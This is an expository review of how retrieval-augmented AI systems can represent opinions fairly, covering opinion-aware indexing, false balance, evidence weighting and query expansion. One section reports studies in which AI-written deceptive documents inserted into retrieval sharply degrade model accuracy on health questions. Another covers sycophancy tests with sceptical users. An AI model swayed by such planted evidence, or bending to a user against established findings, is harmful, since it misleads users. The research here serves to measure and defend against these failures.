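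Opinion-Aware RAG changes the documents before any search begins. A language model reads each post or review, lists its topics, and records the sentiment towards each one and its intensity. It also records the kind of evidence and, for sellers, details such as their revenue band and how long they have been selling. The system then splits the post into a separate document for each topic, with these notes attached, so a post that praises the moderators and complains about fees becomes two documents.

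The team tested this on more than 10,000 documents from a forum for online sellers and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels. They compared 20 passages from the enriched collection with 20 from an ordinary index of the same text, measuring how far each set was from the whole corpus on a sentiment scale from −30 to +30. For the forum, the distance was 8.87 with the ordinary index and 7.24 with the enriched collection, a reduction of 18%. For the hotels, it fell by 24%, 40% and 48%.

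Those results show that better indexing can bring the evidence closer to the corpus, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose topics with already mixed sentiment, and acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. For the forum, they report statistically significant reductions with 10, 40 and 60 passages, but not with 20, the number used for the 18% figure. Much of the improvement may come from splitting posts by topic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared the documents, splitting alone produced a wider spread of sentiment than splitting and adding opinion notes. The notes helped when Mistral Large, another language model, was used.

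Five of the team's colleagues also compared answers to 48 forum questions without knowing which system had produced each answer. They preferred the answers from the enriched collection 79.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%). They were asked which answer better reflected a diverse and holistic range of opinions, so the result measures how broad the answers seemed. Nobody tested whether readers correctly understood how many sellers held each view.

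A critic might worry that such a system would promote fringe or harmful opinions. Agrawal and colleagues reply that they want each view to appear in proportion to how common it is, and that if the system hid views, users could not see what it had excluded. Their reply depends on the corpus accurately reflecting how common each view is, which it no longer does once one side has flooded it.

In a follow-up, *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) go beyond indexing and choose passages so that their mix of sentiment matches a stated target. Their example is a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Across three collections of reviews and forum posts, their methods cut the distance from the target by 43% to 80% compared with ordinary retrieval.

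The effect on answers was less clear. A panel of five language models compared answers written from five passages. One of the target-matching methods beat ordinary retrieval 51 times, lost eight times and tied 97 times. A simpler method, which spread the passages across the sentiment scale without any target, beat ordinary retrieval 54 times and lost seven times. Target matching led the simpler method by eight percentage points when the judges considered whether an answer showed how common each view was, but the lead disappeared when they considered only whether every view appeared. Someone comparing two retrieval methods therefore has to choose a target before deciding which is better.

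### More kinds of opinion, fewer kinds of seller

In the forum experiment, the spread of sentiment in the 20 passages rose by 27%, but the passages came from a narrower range of sellers, a result Agrawal and colleagues had not expected. The share of revenue bands with at least one passage fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, a relative drop of 13%. Coverage of experience levels fell by about 7%.

Much of this is because the ordinary index returned off-topic posts from many kinds of seller, which made its results look broad. On average, only about five of its 20 passages mentioned the topic of the question, compared with about seven from the enriched collection. Among on-topic posts, coverage of revenue bands rose from 42.9% with the ordinary index to 47.0% with the enriched collection, and coverage of experience levels rose from 40.5% to 53.3%. Developers should therefore measure coverage only among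 passages that are relevant to the question.

Even so, the on-topic posts from the enriched collection covered fewer than half the revenue bands on average. An answer based on them could get the balance of sentiment right and still leave out the smallest sellers, who may have different complaints. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) makes the general point that a sample can be representative on one characteristic and not on another.

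Adding characteristics soon creates more combinations than a small set of passages can cover. In the car-ban example, three stances and four groups (residents, shopkeepers, disabled people and commuters) make 12 combinations, but the set has room for only five passages. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided their census data into 54 groups by age, sex and race, but they had tens of thousands of people to fill them. Matching each characteristic separately is easier, but a set might then include two passages opposing the ban and two from shopkeepers without including any from a shopkeeper who opposes it. With so few passages, a developer has to choose the one or two characteristics that matter most for the question and accept gaps in the rest.

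### Who lists the positions

Like the coverage scores, most of these targets depend on who lists the positions. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* gives the example of election participation, where an account should cover people who voted, people who didn't and people who were not eligible. If the list included only voters and non-voters, a set of passages that left out ineligible people could still get a full score.

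Chasalow and Levy illustrate the difficulty with Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", in which a group tries to assemble a body that represents all of humanity. The same member might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, or men with red beards, and the only perfect congress is the whole world. Chasalow and Levy write that, in practice, people include a characteristic either because it is likely to affect the result or because it matters socially or politically. Disabled drivers may be too few to change the results of a city-wide survey much, but they belong in an answer about car bans because a ban could affect them severely.

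The same paper shows how a list-maker's assumptions can exclude people. In *Middletown*, a bestselling study from 1929, Robert and Helen Lynd wrote that they had looked for a city as representative as possible of American life. They chose Muncie, Indiana, partly because its population was unusually homogeneous, and they left its Black residents out of the results. Many newspaper readers nevertheless took the book as a picture of the whole country.

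The balance also depends on how finely the list divides positions. If each position gets the same number of places, a list that has one position for supporters of a car ban and one for opponents gives opponents half the places. Splitting supporters into those who want a ban all day and those who want one during shopping hours cuts the opponents' share to a third, even though nobody has changed their mind. Proportional shares preserve a side's total but can leave out views within it. A side with 40% gets two of five places, so if it contains four views of 10% each, two of them get no place.

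A developer can reduce these problems by asking people from each side to check the list of positions before anyone runs a search. The developer can also merge or split a few positions to see how much the evidence set changes. If a small change in the list reverses the balance, the result depends on the choice of categories.

### Why a corpus is a poor sample of a population

Agrawal and colleagues treat their corpus as a sample of the population's opinions and acknowledge that it may be biased. People with strong feelings are more likely to write a review, and organisations with press officers publish more than individuals do. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a collection of church images, two-thirds of which came from Germany, France, the UK and Spain. Its creators thought this probably reflected how active the local Wikipedia communities were rather than where Europe's churches are.

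Collecting more documents doesn't necessarily help. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its presidential poll and still predicted the wrong winner, partly because supporters of the losing candidate were more likely to reply. Schouten and colleagues describe a 1998 Dutch survey in which official registers showed that 15.0% of the sample had at least one parent born abroad. After a month, 47% of the sample had responded, and the figure among them was 12.9%. Interviewers spent another month raising the response rate to 60%, but the figure fell to 12.5% because they had mostly reached more of the same kinds of people. Fetching 100 passages instead of 20 has a similar limitation, because a retriever can't find the opinions of people who never wrote anything.

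A survey can correct for this where one exists. Thakur and colleagues' method can use an outside target, such as survey results or star ratings, instead of the corpus's own shares. Without a survey, the system should describe the shares as shares of documents. It can say that 12 of the 20 pages it found support a ban, but not that most people do, because the pages aren't a measure of public opinion.

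### Using different targets for different parts of a question

Separating factual questions from questions of opinion helps in choosing a target, but many real questions contain both. Whether a city should ban cars depends partly on how bans have affected pollution and trade elsewhere, partly on what residents want, and partly on how much weight to give each effect. For the facts, a developer would do best to follow the systematic reviewers' methods as far as time allows. For residents' wishes, the right evidence is a survey of the people affected, and someone has to decide whether they include commuters from outside the city. For the value judgement, one good passage for each main position is a reasonable minimum, since no percentage can show which position is right.

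## False balance and the weight of evidence

Retrieving one good passage for each main position may suit a dispute over values, but on a factual question it can create what critics of journalism call false balance, in which positions appear equally supported even though the evidence for them is unequal.

Developers who try to prevent one-sided answers can easily create false balance. A system that retrieves an opposing passage for every question will retrieve one even when asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, and the model then has to handle that passage. Much of the research on how false balance affects people concerns news reporting, where editors had to choose whether to include opposing views long before AI developers did.

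### Balanced coverage of climate change

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied how the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They drew 636 articles at random, about 18% of the total according to the news site ScienceBlog, and coded each on the human contribution to warming and on what should be done about it. Another news site, Energy Daily, reported that 52.7% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and to the opposing view. Coverage from 1988 to 1990 had concentrated on the human contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff linked the later shift towards "balanced" accounts to the subject's growing politicisation.

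In the 2008 Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited*, the writer agrees that the study found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that it confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The researchers had judged the press against a general agreement among scientists that "mandatory and immediate action" was needed. Whether humans are warming the planet is a factual question, but the case for compulsory action also depends on costs and who should bear them. A reporter who quotes both sides on a carbon tax may therefore be describing a real disagreement. A developer would hide that disagreement by treating the whole subject of climate change as settled, and would misstate the science by treating it all as contested.

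### What balanced quotations do to readers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested how readers interpret coverage, which counting articles can't show. Every participant saw exact figures for what the experts thought, which should have protected them from being misled.

In one experiment, 393 Americans recruited online each read a statement about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had judged it. The experiment used four statements, and the panel largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% rejected it. The panel was divided on the other two. For example, 38% accepted that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% rejected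 it. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read one comment from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

On the statements with strong agreement, the pair of comments made participants think that the economists agreed less, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on how participants judged the divided statements. Showing the table before or after the comments made little difference to how much agreement participants saw. When Koehler asked them to predict how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement, the distortion was too small to be statistically significant, so the comments may have affected people's general impression more than their numerical estimates.

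Three earlier experiments, with between 195 and 301 participants each, used film reviews. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received, and some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. Those who read the excerpts distinguished slightly less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. In the first experiment, they estimated the good films' average score at 88.4 out of 100, compared with 90.0 among people who saw only the counts. In the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before going on, the figures were 84.0 and 88.9. Koehler suggests that the effect could be stronger in ordinary reading, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

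He offers several possible explanations for the results. People may not discount a comment enough even when they know someone chose it for being unusual. Two opposing comments may also make them think opinion is evenly divided, or the conflict may simply make them less certain. If the second explanation is right, showing comments in proportion to expert opinion should reduce the distortion. The experiments avoided subjects on which people already hold strong views, and they mainly tested what participants thought the experts believed, not the participants' own beliefs.

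Imundo and David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern University, ran three experiments about climate change (Imundo, 2021). Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree, even when they also read the consensus view, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. A statement emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight participants gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*.

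The two sets of results are compatible. Imundo and Rapp show that such a statement helps, and Koehler shows that even exact figures don't fully cancel the effect of two opposing quotations. If a model is given one passage per position and a sentence on how common each position is, and its answer passes all of this on to the reader, the sentence will probably correct only part of the false impression. An answer to a settled question should therefore open with what the evidence shows and keep the dissenting view short.

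### Weight of evidence as a calculation

The weight of evidence for a claim, loosely described by phrases like "most scientists agree", also has an exact definition based on a study's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of getting the study's result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Take the claim that banning cars from a city centre makes its air cleaner. Suppose a study finds cleaner air, and that such a finding has an 80% chance of appearing if bans work and a 20% chance if they don't. Its likelihood ratio is 4. Another study finds no improvement, which has a 40% chance if bans work and a 50% chance if they don't. Its ratio is 0.8, so it counts against the claim, but only weakly. For a claim with probability p:

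odds = p / (1 − p)

odds after a study = odds before it × likelihood ratio

weight of evidence = log(odds after) − log(odds before) = log(likelihood ratio)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weights of separate studies can be added. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* and credit it to a 1950 book by I. J. Good. They measure weight in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 4 adds about 6 decibans, and a ratio of 0.8 subtracts about 1.

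Suppose three independent studies have a ratio of 4 and one has a ratio of 0.8, and that the reader starts at even odds.

| Studies in the evidence set | Odds | Probability that bans clean the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| One supporting, one opposing | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 76% |
| Three supporting, one opposing | 4 × 4 × 4 × 0.8 = 51.2 | 98% |

If the evidence set contains one study from each side, a reader who judges both perfectly would reach only 76%, because two of the supporting studies were left out. A reader who just counts the studies on each side would stay at 50%, because counting also ignores the opposing study's weakness.

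Multiplying assumes that the studies are independent given the truth of the claim, so someone who already knew whether bans work couldn't use one study's result to predict another's. This assumption fails if all three supporting studies used readings from the same air monitors in the same year. If the second and third added nothing new, the correct probability would be 76% again. If those two each multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, the odds would be 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 7.2, or 88%. Counts of experts need the same caution. Koehler cites a figure of about 97% for agreement among climate scientists that humans are warming the planet, but those scientists have read many of the same studies. Their agreement summarises the evidence, so a system that multiplied the odds for both the agreement and the studies would count the same findings twice.

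The final probability also depends on the starting one. A reader who gave the claim only a 10% chance beforehand would reach 85% after all four studies. The weight of the evidence, about 17 decibans, is the same for both readers, so a system can report it without deciding what a user should have believed at the start.

Few studies report a likelihood ratio, so a developer might ask a language model to estimate one for each passage. Igoe and colleagues give good reason not to rely on these estimates. They built a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a given drug makes a gene less active in a given type of cancer cell. In part of the test, they showed models up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and asked for a probability after each. They compared the size of each change in a model's probability with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. In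 this comparison, a slope of 1 would mean the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and the open model Qwen3 all overreacted to single results. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning first, its changes were about eight times too large (a slope of 0.13, where 1 would be correct). A version the researchers trained for the task reached 0.89. The two commercial models were better than chance at ranking likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but by the usual measure of forecasting error their probabilities were no better than saying 50% every time. The benchmark used short, structured summaries, so models may do better or worse with ordinary prose. Still, multiplying several exaggerated ratios makes the exaggeration worse. It is safer to have a model sort passages into rough grades of strength and to take the overall judgement from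 a published review where one exists.

### When one side's documents are wrong

The car-ban calculation assumes that every study was done honestly. On the web, the opposing passage may be false, and a system that looks only at stance will still count it as the other side.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used 49 health questions with answers based on medical evidence, 22 about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health. Human assessors had already marked documents as helpful or harmful, depending on whether they agreed with the medical consensus. The researchers also used deceptive documents written by a language model. The model wrote the most effective kind from only the question and the wrong answer.

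The table gives GPT-4.1's results on the general health questions, worded in a way that presupposed the correct answer.

| Documents given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One helpful | 97.4% |
| One harmful, by a human writer | 50.9% |
| One deceptive | 1.7% |
| One helpful, then one deceptive | 39.1% |
| One deceptive, then one helpful | 45.0% |
| Eight helpful passages, then two deceptive | 100% |
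| Eight deceptive passages, then two helpful | 4% |

When given one true document and one false one, the model answered correctly less than half the time, although it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly with no documents. The true document offset part of the false one's effect, but a developer who added the false document for balance would still have made the model much less accurate.

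When eight of the ten passages were helpful, the two deceptive ones had no effect. Amirshahi and colleagues tested no mixture between eight-to-two and two-to-eight, so the experiment doesn't show where the tipping point lies. They also always put the majority first, but order made little difference in the pairs, so it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

GPT-4.1 resisted harmful documents better on well-known subjects. Given one such document written by a human and a neutrally worded question, it answered correctly 70.3% of the time about COVID-19 and 37.7% of the time about general health. The researchers suspect that developers had trained it more heavily on pandemic misinformation. If so, a model's own knowledge protects users least on obscure questions, such as whether duct tape removes warts, where they are also least likely to notice a mistake.

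Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, studied passages that people had posted in ordinary discussion, rather than deliberate attacks like those deceptive documents. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each labelled true or false based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit. All eight models were less accurate with retrieved documents than without, although their instructions included a warning that the documents might be wrong or irrelevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one document and 68.6% with five. GPT-4o fell less, from 67.3% to 64.8% with one and 65.9% with five. The retriever returned at least one misleading document for 21% of claims when it retrieved one document and for 45% when it retrieved five.

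Zeng and colleagues also gave the models only misleading documents, and every model scored below 50%. That result follows partly from how they defined "misleading": a document got the label if it had caused GPT-4 to give the wrong verdict. The drop with ordinary retrieval doesn't depend on those labels, but it does depend on using Reddit as the only source, and a collection that included official statistics might well have helped. In a comparison on 64 examples, two people with little political knowledge did better with the documents, and two experts were accurate with or without them, but four people are too few to establish how humans and models differ.

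Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist false documents better. The lesson for choosing evidence is less likely to become outdated. A passage should pass a quality check before it fills a place reserved for its side. If no opposing passage passes, that place should stay empty.

### When the user doubts the science

A model might also produce false balance on its own, through sycophancy towards a user who doubts an established finding. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models for this, using questions on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution and no retrieved documents. The messages ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 responses, Cheon measured how often the models used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or treat two sides as comparable.

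None of the three models adopted false balance. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B asserted the consensus about three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5-7B asserted it somewhat more often but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was equally sceptical. Over five turns of increasingly sceptical conversation about climate change, Llama became less firm about the basic facts but corrected myths more strongly. Cheon used a modest number of questions for the longer conversations, so the size of that change is uncertain.

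These are among the best-known scientific disputes, and the reassuring result may not carry over to less familiar ones. In the health study, GPT-4.1's score without documents fell from 24 out of 27 to 18 when the general questions presupposed the wrong answer. Its score on the COVID-19 questions didn't fall. Developers should therefore test sceptical wording on obscure questions as well as famous ones, and over several turns.

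### Rules that editors and developers use

Editors have written rules for this problem, but the rules differ in what should be weighed. Under Wikipedia's policy of due weight, an article covers each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Under the BBC's standard of due impartiality, the right balance depends on the subject. Koehler quotes a 2014 document in which the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, stressed the importance of trying to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making that clear to audiences. He also quotes the 2012 ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, which commits its journalists to acknowledging when the evidence weighs heavily on one side.

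Prominence, agreement and evidence usually favor the same view, but not always. Suppose 20 small studies of car bans find cleaner air, and one large, careful study finds no improvement. Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, an article would give the large study little space until other reliable sources took it up. A journalist following NPR's rule could put it first if they judged it better than all the others. Wikipedia's approach is the easiest to automate, because a program can count sources once someone has listed the reliable ones, but it reproduces any slant in what those sources publish. NPR's approach follows the weight of evidence most closely and takes the most skill to apply. None of the three approaches defines how one-sided the evidence must be before a question counts as settled.

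AI developers have written similar instructions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to give perspectives attention according to the strength of the evidence behind them. Such instructions govern how a model writes. If the evidence set contains one study from each side, the model can't infer from those passages that the retriever omitted two more studies supporting one side. The system has to supply that information, for example by adding a review article or a note on what else the search found.

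### Sorting the question before choosing the evidence

The rules are easier to apply if the system first identifies the type of question. A developer could follow the procedure below by hand for common topics or give it to a model as instructions.

1. Separate the factual claims, such as whether car bans clean the air, from the value judgements, such as whether cleaner air is worth the inconvenience.
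2. For the value judgements, choose a passage for each main position and add the facts that each relies on.
3. For each factual claim, look for systematic reviews and statements from independent expert bodies. Fix the standard for "settled" before searching. It might be that two independent reviews reach the same answer and no review of similar quality contradicts them.
4. If the claim meets the standard, choose the evidence that best shows why. Include the dissenting view if the user asks about it or is likely to meet it elsewhere, along with the reasons experts reject it.
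5. If it doesn't, treat it as an open empirical question. Choose the best evidence for each answer, and state which way it leans and how strongly.

The procedure can go wrong in two directions. If it treats a settled question as open, the user gets false balance. If it treats an open question as settled, the user never learns of a real dispute. The two mistakes may not be equally bad, and a simple calculation shows how that should affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the question really is settled, a the harm from wrongly closing an open question, and b the harm from wrongly opening a settled one. Calling it settled causes less expected harm when:

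p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly calling a question settled is nine times as harmful as wrongly calling it open, the system should be more than 90% sure before it calls the question settled. For a question about an emergency treatment, where doubt could cause a fatal delay, wrongly calling it open may be the more harmful error, and the threshold then falls below 50%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but writing down even a rough ratio lets others see what the developer assumed.

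Developers should count how often a system treats an open question as settled separately from how often it treats a settled question as open, because a system that calls everything open never makes the first mistake. They should also check whether the mistakes favour one political side, since a system might state settled facts plainly when they are unwelcome to the right but hedge when they are unwelcome to the left, or the reverse. The test set therefore needs some settled questions whose answers are unwelcome to the left and some whose answers are unwelcome to the right.

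User complaints are a poor substitute for that check. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among people who called themselves left-wing, 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% saw a left-wing bias. Among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% saw a right-wing bias. An organisation could get equal numbers of complaints from both sides and still be wrong about the facts.

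### Settled questions as controls

Any method that adds opposing passages needs to be tested on questions where it shouldn't change the answer. These controls should include questions with well-supported answers that some people dispute, because if nobody disputes an answer, there are no bad passages for the retriever to find. The health questions in Amirshahi and colleagues' study are a useful model because the collection contains both helpful and harmful documents for each one.

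For each control, a grader records whether the answer is correct and whether it would make a reader think experts are divided. The second check is necessary because an answer can reach the right conclusion after giving half its length to a discredited view. A developer would compare the results with and without the method. Suppose the method reduces one-sided answers on contested questions from 60% to 45% but raises misleading answers on settled ones from 2% to 10%. If most users ask settled questions, the system may mislead more people than before.

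A developer who finds no failures among 50 control questions can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 questions without a failure.

### Who decides what is settled

One objection is that someone has to judge the weight of the evidence, and experts have been wrong before. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was usually responsible. A system that followed the consensus of the time would have given their work little space. The danger also grows with the number of users, because a company that wrongly marks a question as settled could hide a sound minority view from millions of people, whereas one newspaper's mistake affects its own readers.

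However, equal representation still requires someone to judge which claims deserve a place, and nearly everyone would leave out some, such as the claim that the earth is flat. Guaranteeing equal space also rewards people who manufacture counter-claims, especially where the honest evidence all points one way. And the rule would give all the dissenters who turned out to be wrong as much space as the ones people remember for being right.

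A better reply is that a settled question can reopen. In the car-ban example, the four studies gave a probability of 98%. A later study whose result was 100 times as likely if bans don't work as if they do (a likelihood ratio of 0.01) would lower that to 34%, but only if the system found the study. So the label "settled" should limit how much space dissent gets in the answer, but should never stop the system from searching for it. Each label also needs a date and a reason, so that people can challenge it and the developer knows when to check it again.

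Relying on outside reviews instead of the company's own opinion reduces the company's power but doesn't remove it, because the company still chooses which reviewers to trust. Expert bodies can also come under political pressure, or go beyond the evidence and recommend policies. For many of the narrow questions people ask a chatbot, nobody has written a review. In those cases, the system should treat the question as open and tell the user how little evidence there is, even if every passage it found agrees.

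## Broadening the search with several queries

Even after a system identifies a question as contested, it may find evidence for only one side. A search that uses only the user's words takes on any slant they have. Query expansion means searching with several rewritten or added queries and merging the results. Developers adopted it mainly to find relevant documents that a first search had missed, so many of the published tests don't show whether it also finds positions that the first search missed.

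### How wording slants the results

Chen and Choi measured the slant by searching with statements instead of questions. They searched once with a statement such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and once with its opposite, and calculated how far the top five passages leaned:

lean = (p − n) / p

Here p is the percentage of passages that support the proposition in the original question, and n is the percentage that oppose it. On Wikipedia, every retriever's results leaned further towards the proposition when the query supported it and less when the query opposed it. The pattern was the same on the web collections, except with DPR, an older retriever trained on Wikipedia.

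Real users often give subtler cues. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested such cues on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, and the two queries in each pair were about the same aspect of the same story. In a pair on a proposed rise in the US minimum wage, the left-leaning query was about whether the rise was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one was about whether it would unfairly cost some workers their jobs.

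All six retrievers leaned slightly towards the query's own side. The researchers scored each query by subtracting the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. The gap between the two queries in each pair could range from −2 to 2, and it averaged between 0.02 and 0.05. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes a query's score by 0.2, so the average gap amounts to one such replacement in every four to nine pairs. When the researchers counted only articles that two language models judged relevant, the gap was 0.06 to 0.09.

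Tang and colleagues also used real questions from two Reddit forums, one where users ask liberals questions and one where they ask conservatives. Among the relevant articles, the gap was 0.07 to 0.20. This range is less certain because only 40% of the searches found any relevant articles in the top ten, and because liberals and conservatives tend to ask about different subjects.

In a balanced collection, political cues alone tilt the evidence a little. A query that asks for one side, such as "benefits of banning cars", probably tilts it much more. Replacing partisan words may not remove even the small effect. When Tang and colleagues adjusted for how typical each query's words were of one side, most of the gap between the paired queries remained. One likely reason is that the paired queries often ask about different effects, and an article about job losses is a better match for a question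 about job losses.

### Ways to rewrite a question

Suppose a resident types "Why is banning cars from the city centre a good idea?" The table shows what the main methods might search for.

| Method | Invented search text |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | Effects of banning cars from a city centre |
| Paraphrases | Advantages of a car-free centre; reasons to keep cars out of the centre |
| Sub-questions | How do car bans affect air quality? How do they affect shops? How do disabled people reach the centre? |
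| Hypothetical answer | Cities that banned cars from their centres have cleaner air, less noise and safer streets. |
| One query per position | A car ban would make the centre cleaner and safer. A car ban would take trade from shops and shut out disabled drivers. The city should ban cars only during shopping hours. |

Neutral rewriting removes the request for one side and needs only one extra query. It doesn't guarantee balanced results, because retrievers given an ordinary question still tend to favour the supporting side, as the BERDS tests showed. Rewriting has also had mixed results with other differences in wording. Tang and colleagues compared health questions in African American Language, a variety of English, with questions in mainstream English. All six retrievers ranked the correct reply from a doctor lower for the African American Language questions. Translating those questions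 into mainstream English helped only the weaker retrievers and didn't close the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in what the two groups of patients asked about.

Paraphrases can help when documents use different words from the user, such as "access restrictions" instead of "ban". RAG-Fusion, a popular method, searches with several rewrites of the question and merges the lists of results. *DMQR-RAG* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports that RAG-Fusion's rewrites tend to be nearly identical. Both paraphrases in the table are still requests for the case in favour, and adding more of the same kind would not change that.

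Sub-questions divide the subject into parts, and some of those parts will lead to counter-evidence even if nobody asks for it. A search about shops should find both the shops that gained from a ban and the ones that lost. The result depends on which parts the model lists, since a model that lists only air, noise and safety would leave out the shops. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes a version in which the model answers the sub-questions in order and sees its earlier answers. A one-sided first answer could then slant the rest, so running the searches separately is safer on a contested question.

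### Searching with an invented answer

A question and its answer often share few words. To address this, *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. A language model writes an answer, and the system searches for real passages that resemble it. The invented answer may contain errors, but the system uses it only for searching, not as evidence.

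HyDE can generate several answers and average their embeddings, with the question's own embedding included:

search vector = (answer 1 + … + answer N + question) / (N + 1)

Averaging the answers works badly when they disagree. Gao and colleagues assume that the query is unambiguous, and leave ambiguous queries and diversity to future work. HyDE scores a passage by its inner product with the search vector, which equals the average of its inner products with the separate answers and the question. Suppose the model writes four answers in favour of a car ban and one against. A supporting passage might score 0.8 with each favourable answer and 0.6 with the opposing one, while an opposing passage scores 0.6 with each favourable answer and 0.8 with the opposing one. If the question is left out for simplicity, the supporting passage averages 0.76 and the opposing passage 0.64.

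supporting passage: (4 × 0.8 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.76

opposing passage: (4 × 0.6 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.64

The supporting passage scores higher, even though one of the five answers described the opposing side. If the system searched with the opposing answer separately, the opposing passage would score higher, at 0.8 to 0.6.

*Query2doc* (2023) keeps the original query and adds the invented text to it. In a keyword search, a long invented passage can then outweigh the user's few words. *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the original query five times to counter this. The repetition protects the user's meaning, but it also gives extra weight to any slant in the user's wording.

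Li and colleagues combine several of these methods. They criticise earlier rewrites for being too similar and want each one to add information that the others lack. Suppose the resident had written: "Hi, I've lived by the market for 20 years and the council wants to ban cars from the centre. Why is that a good idea?" Their system, DMQR-RAG, would add four rewrites:

- A general rewrite removes the chatter: "Why is banning cars from the city centre a good idea?"
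- A keyword rewrite keeps the main terms: "car ban, city centre, council, benefits".
- A pseudo-answer adds information: "A ban reduces pollution and noise and makes the streets safer."
- Core content extraction drops the lesser details: "benefits of a city-centre car ban".

The four rewrites differ in length and detail, but all of them search for benefits. Li and colleagues designed them to vary how much information the query contains, not its stance.

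### One query for each position

The most direct method is to have a model list the positions and write a query for each. A retriever's tendency to favour the side stated in the query causes one-sided results, but when each position has its own query, the same tendency helps retrieve evidence for each. Chen and Choi say this tendency partly explains why their expansion method helped.

Gao and colleagues' results also support writing search text that argues for the side a developer wants to find. In one test, the system had to find the best counter-argument to a passage. Searching with the passage itself scored 37.9 out of 100 for how well the top ten results were ranked. The score rose to 46.6 when a model first wrote a counter-argument and the system searched with that instead.

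On a settled question, a query for the opposing side will return whatever denials the collection contains, so the quality check described earlier matters even more.

### Merging the lists

Each query produces its own ranked list, and the system has to combine the lists into one evidence set. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), which dates from 2009. It ignores the retriever's scores and adds up a value based on the passage's rank in each list where it appears:

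RRF score = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose a system runs five queries about the car ban, four in favour and one against. A supporting passage comes tenth in all four favourable lists, so it scores 4/70, or about 0.057. A passage about shops losing trade comes first in the opposing list and doesn't appear in the others, so it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The supporting passage ranks higher, and would still do so if it came 183rd in all four lists. When each list has only ten passages, any passage that appears in at least two lists outranks every passage that appears in only one.

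Rewarding agreement makes sense when the system is looking for one right document, because several queries are unlikely to find the same wrong one by chance. On a contested question, the developer adds the opposing query to find passages that the other queries miss. RRF ranks those passages below the ones that the favourable queries share, so they can be lost when the system cuts the list to five. Lowering the constant would help the opposing passage, but it would win in this example only if the constant were below 2. First place in any list would then count for a lot, even if the query was poor.

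Chen and Choi instead take the top passage from each list in turn, then the second from each, and skip duplicates. If the four favourable queries return identical lists, this method alternates between supporting and opposing passages and selects three supporting and two opposing, whereas RRF would choose five supporting passages. If the four favourable lists each start with a different passage, only one of the five selected passages is opposing.

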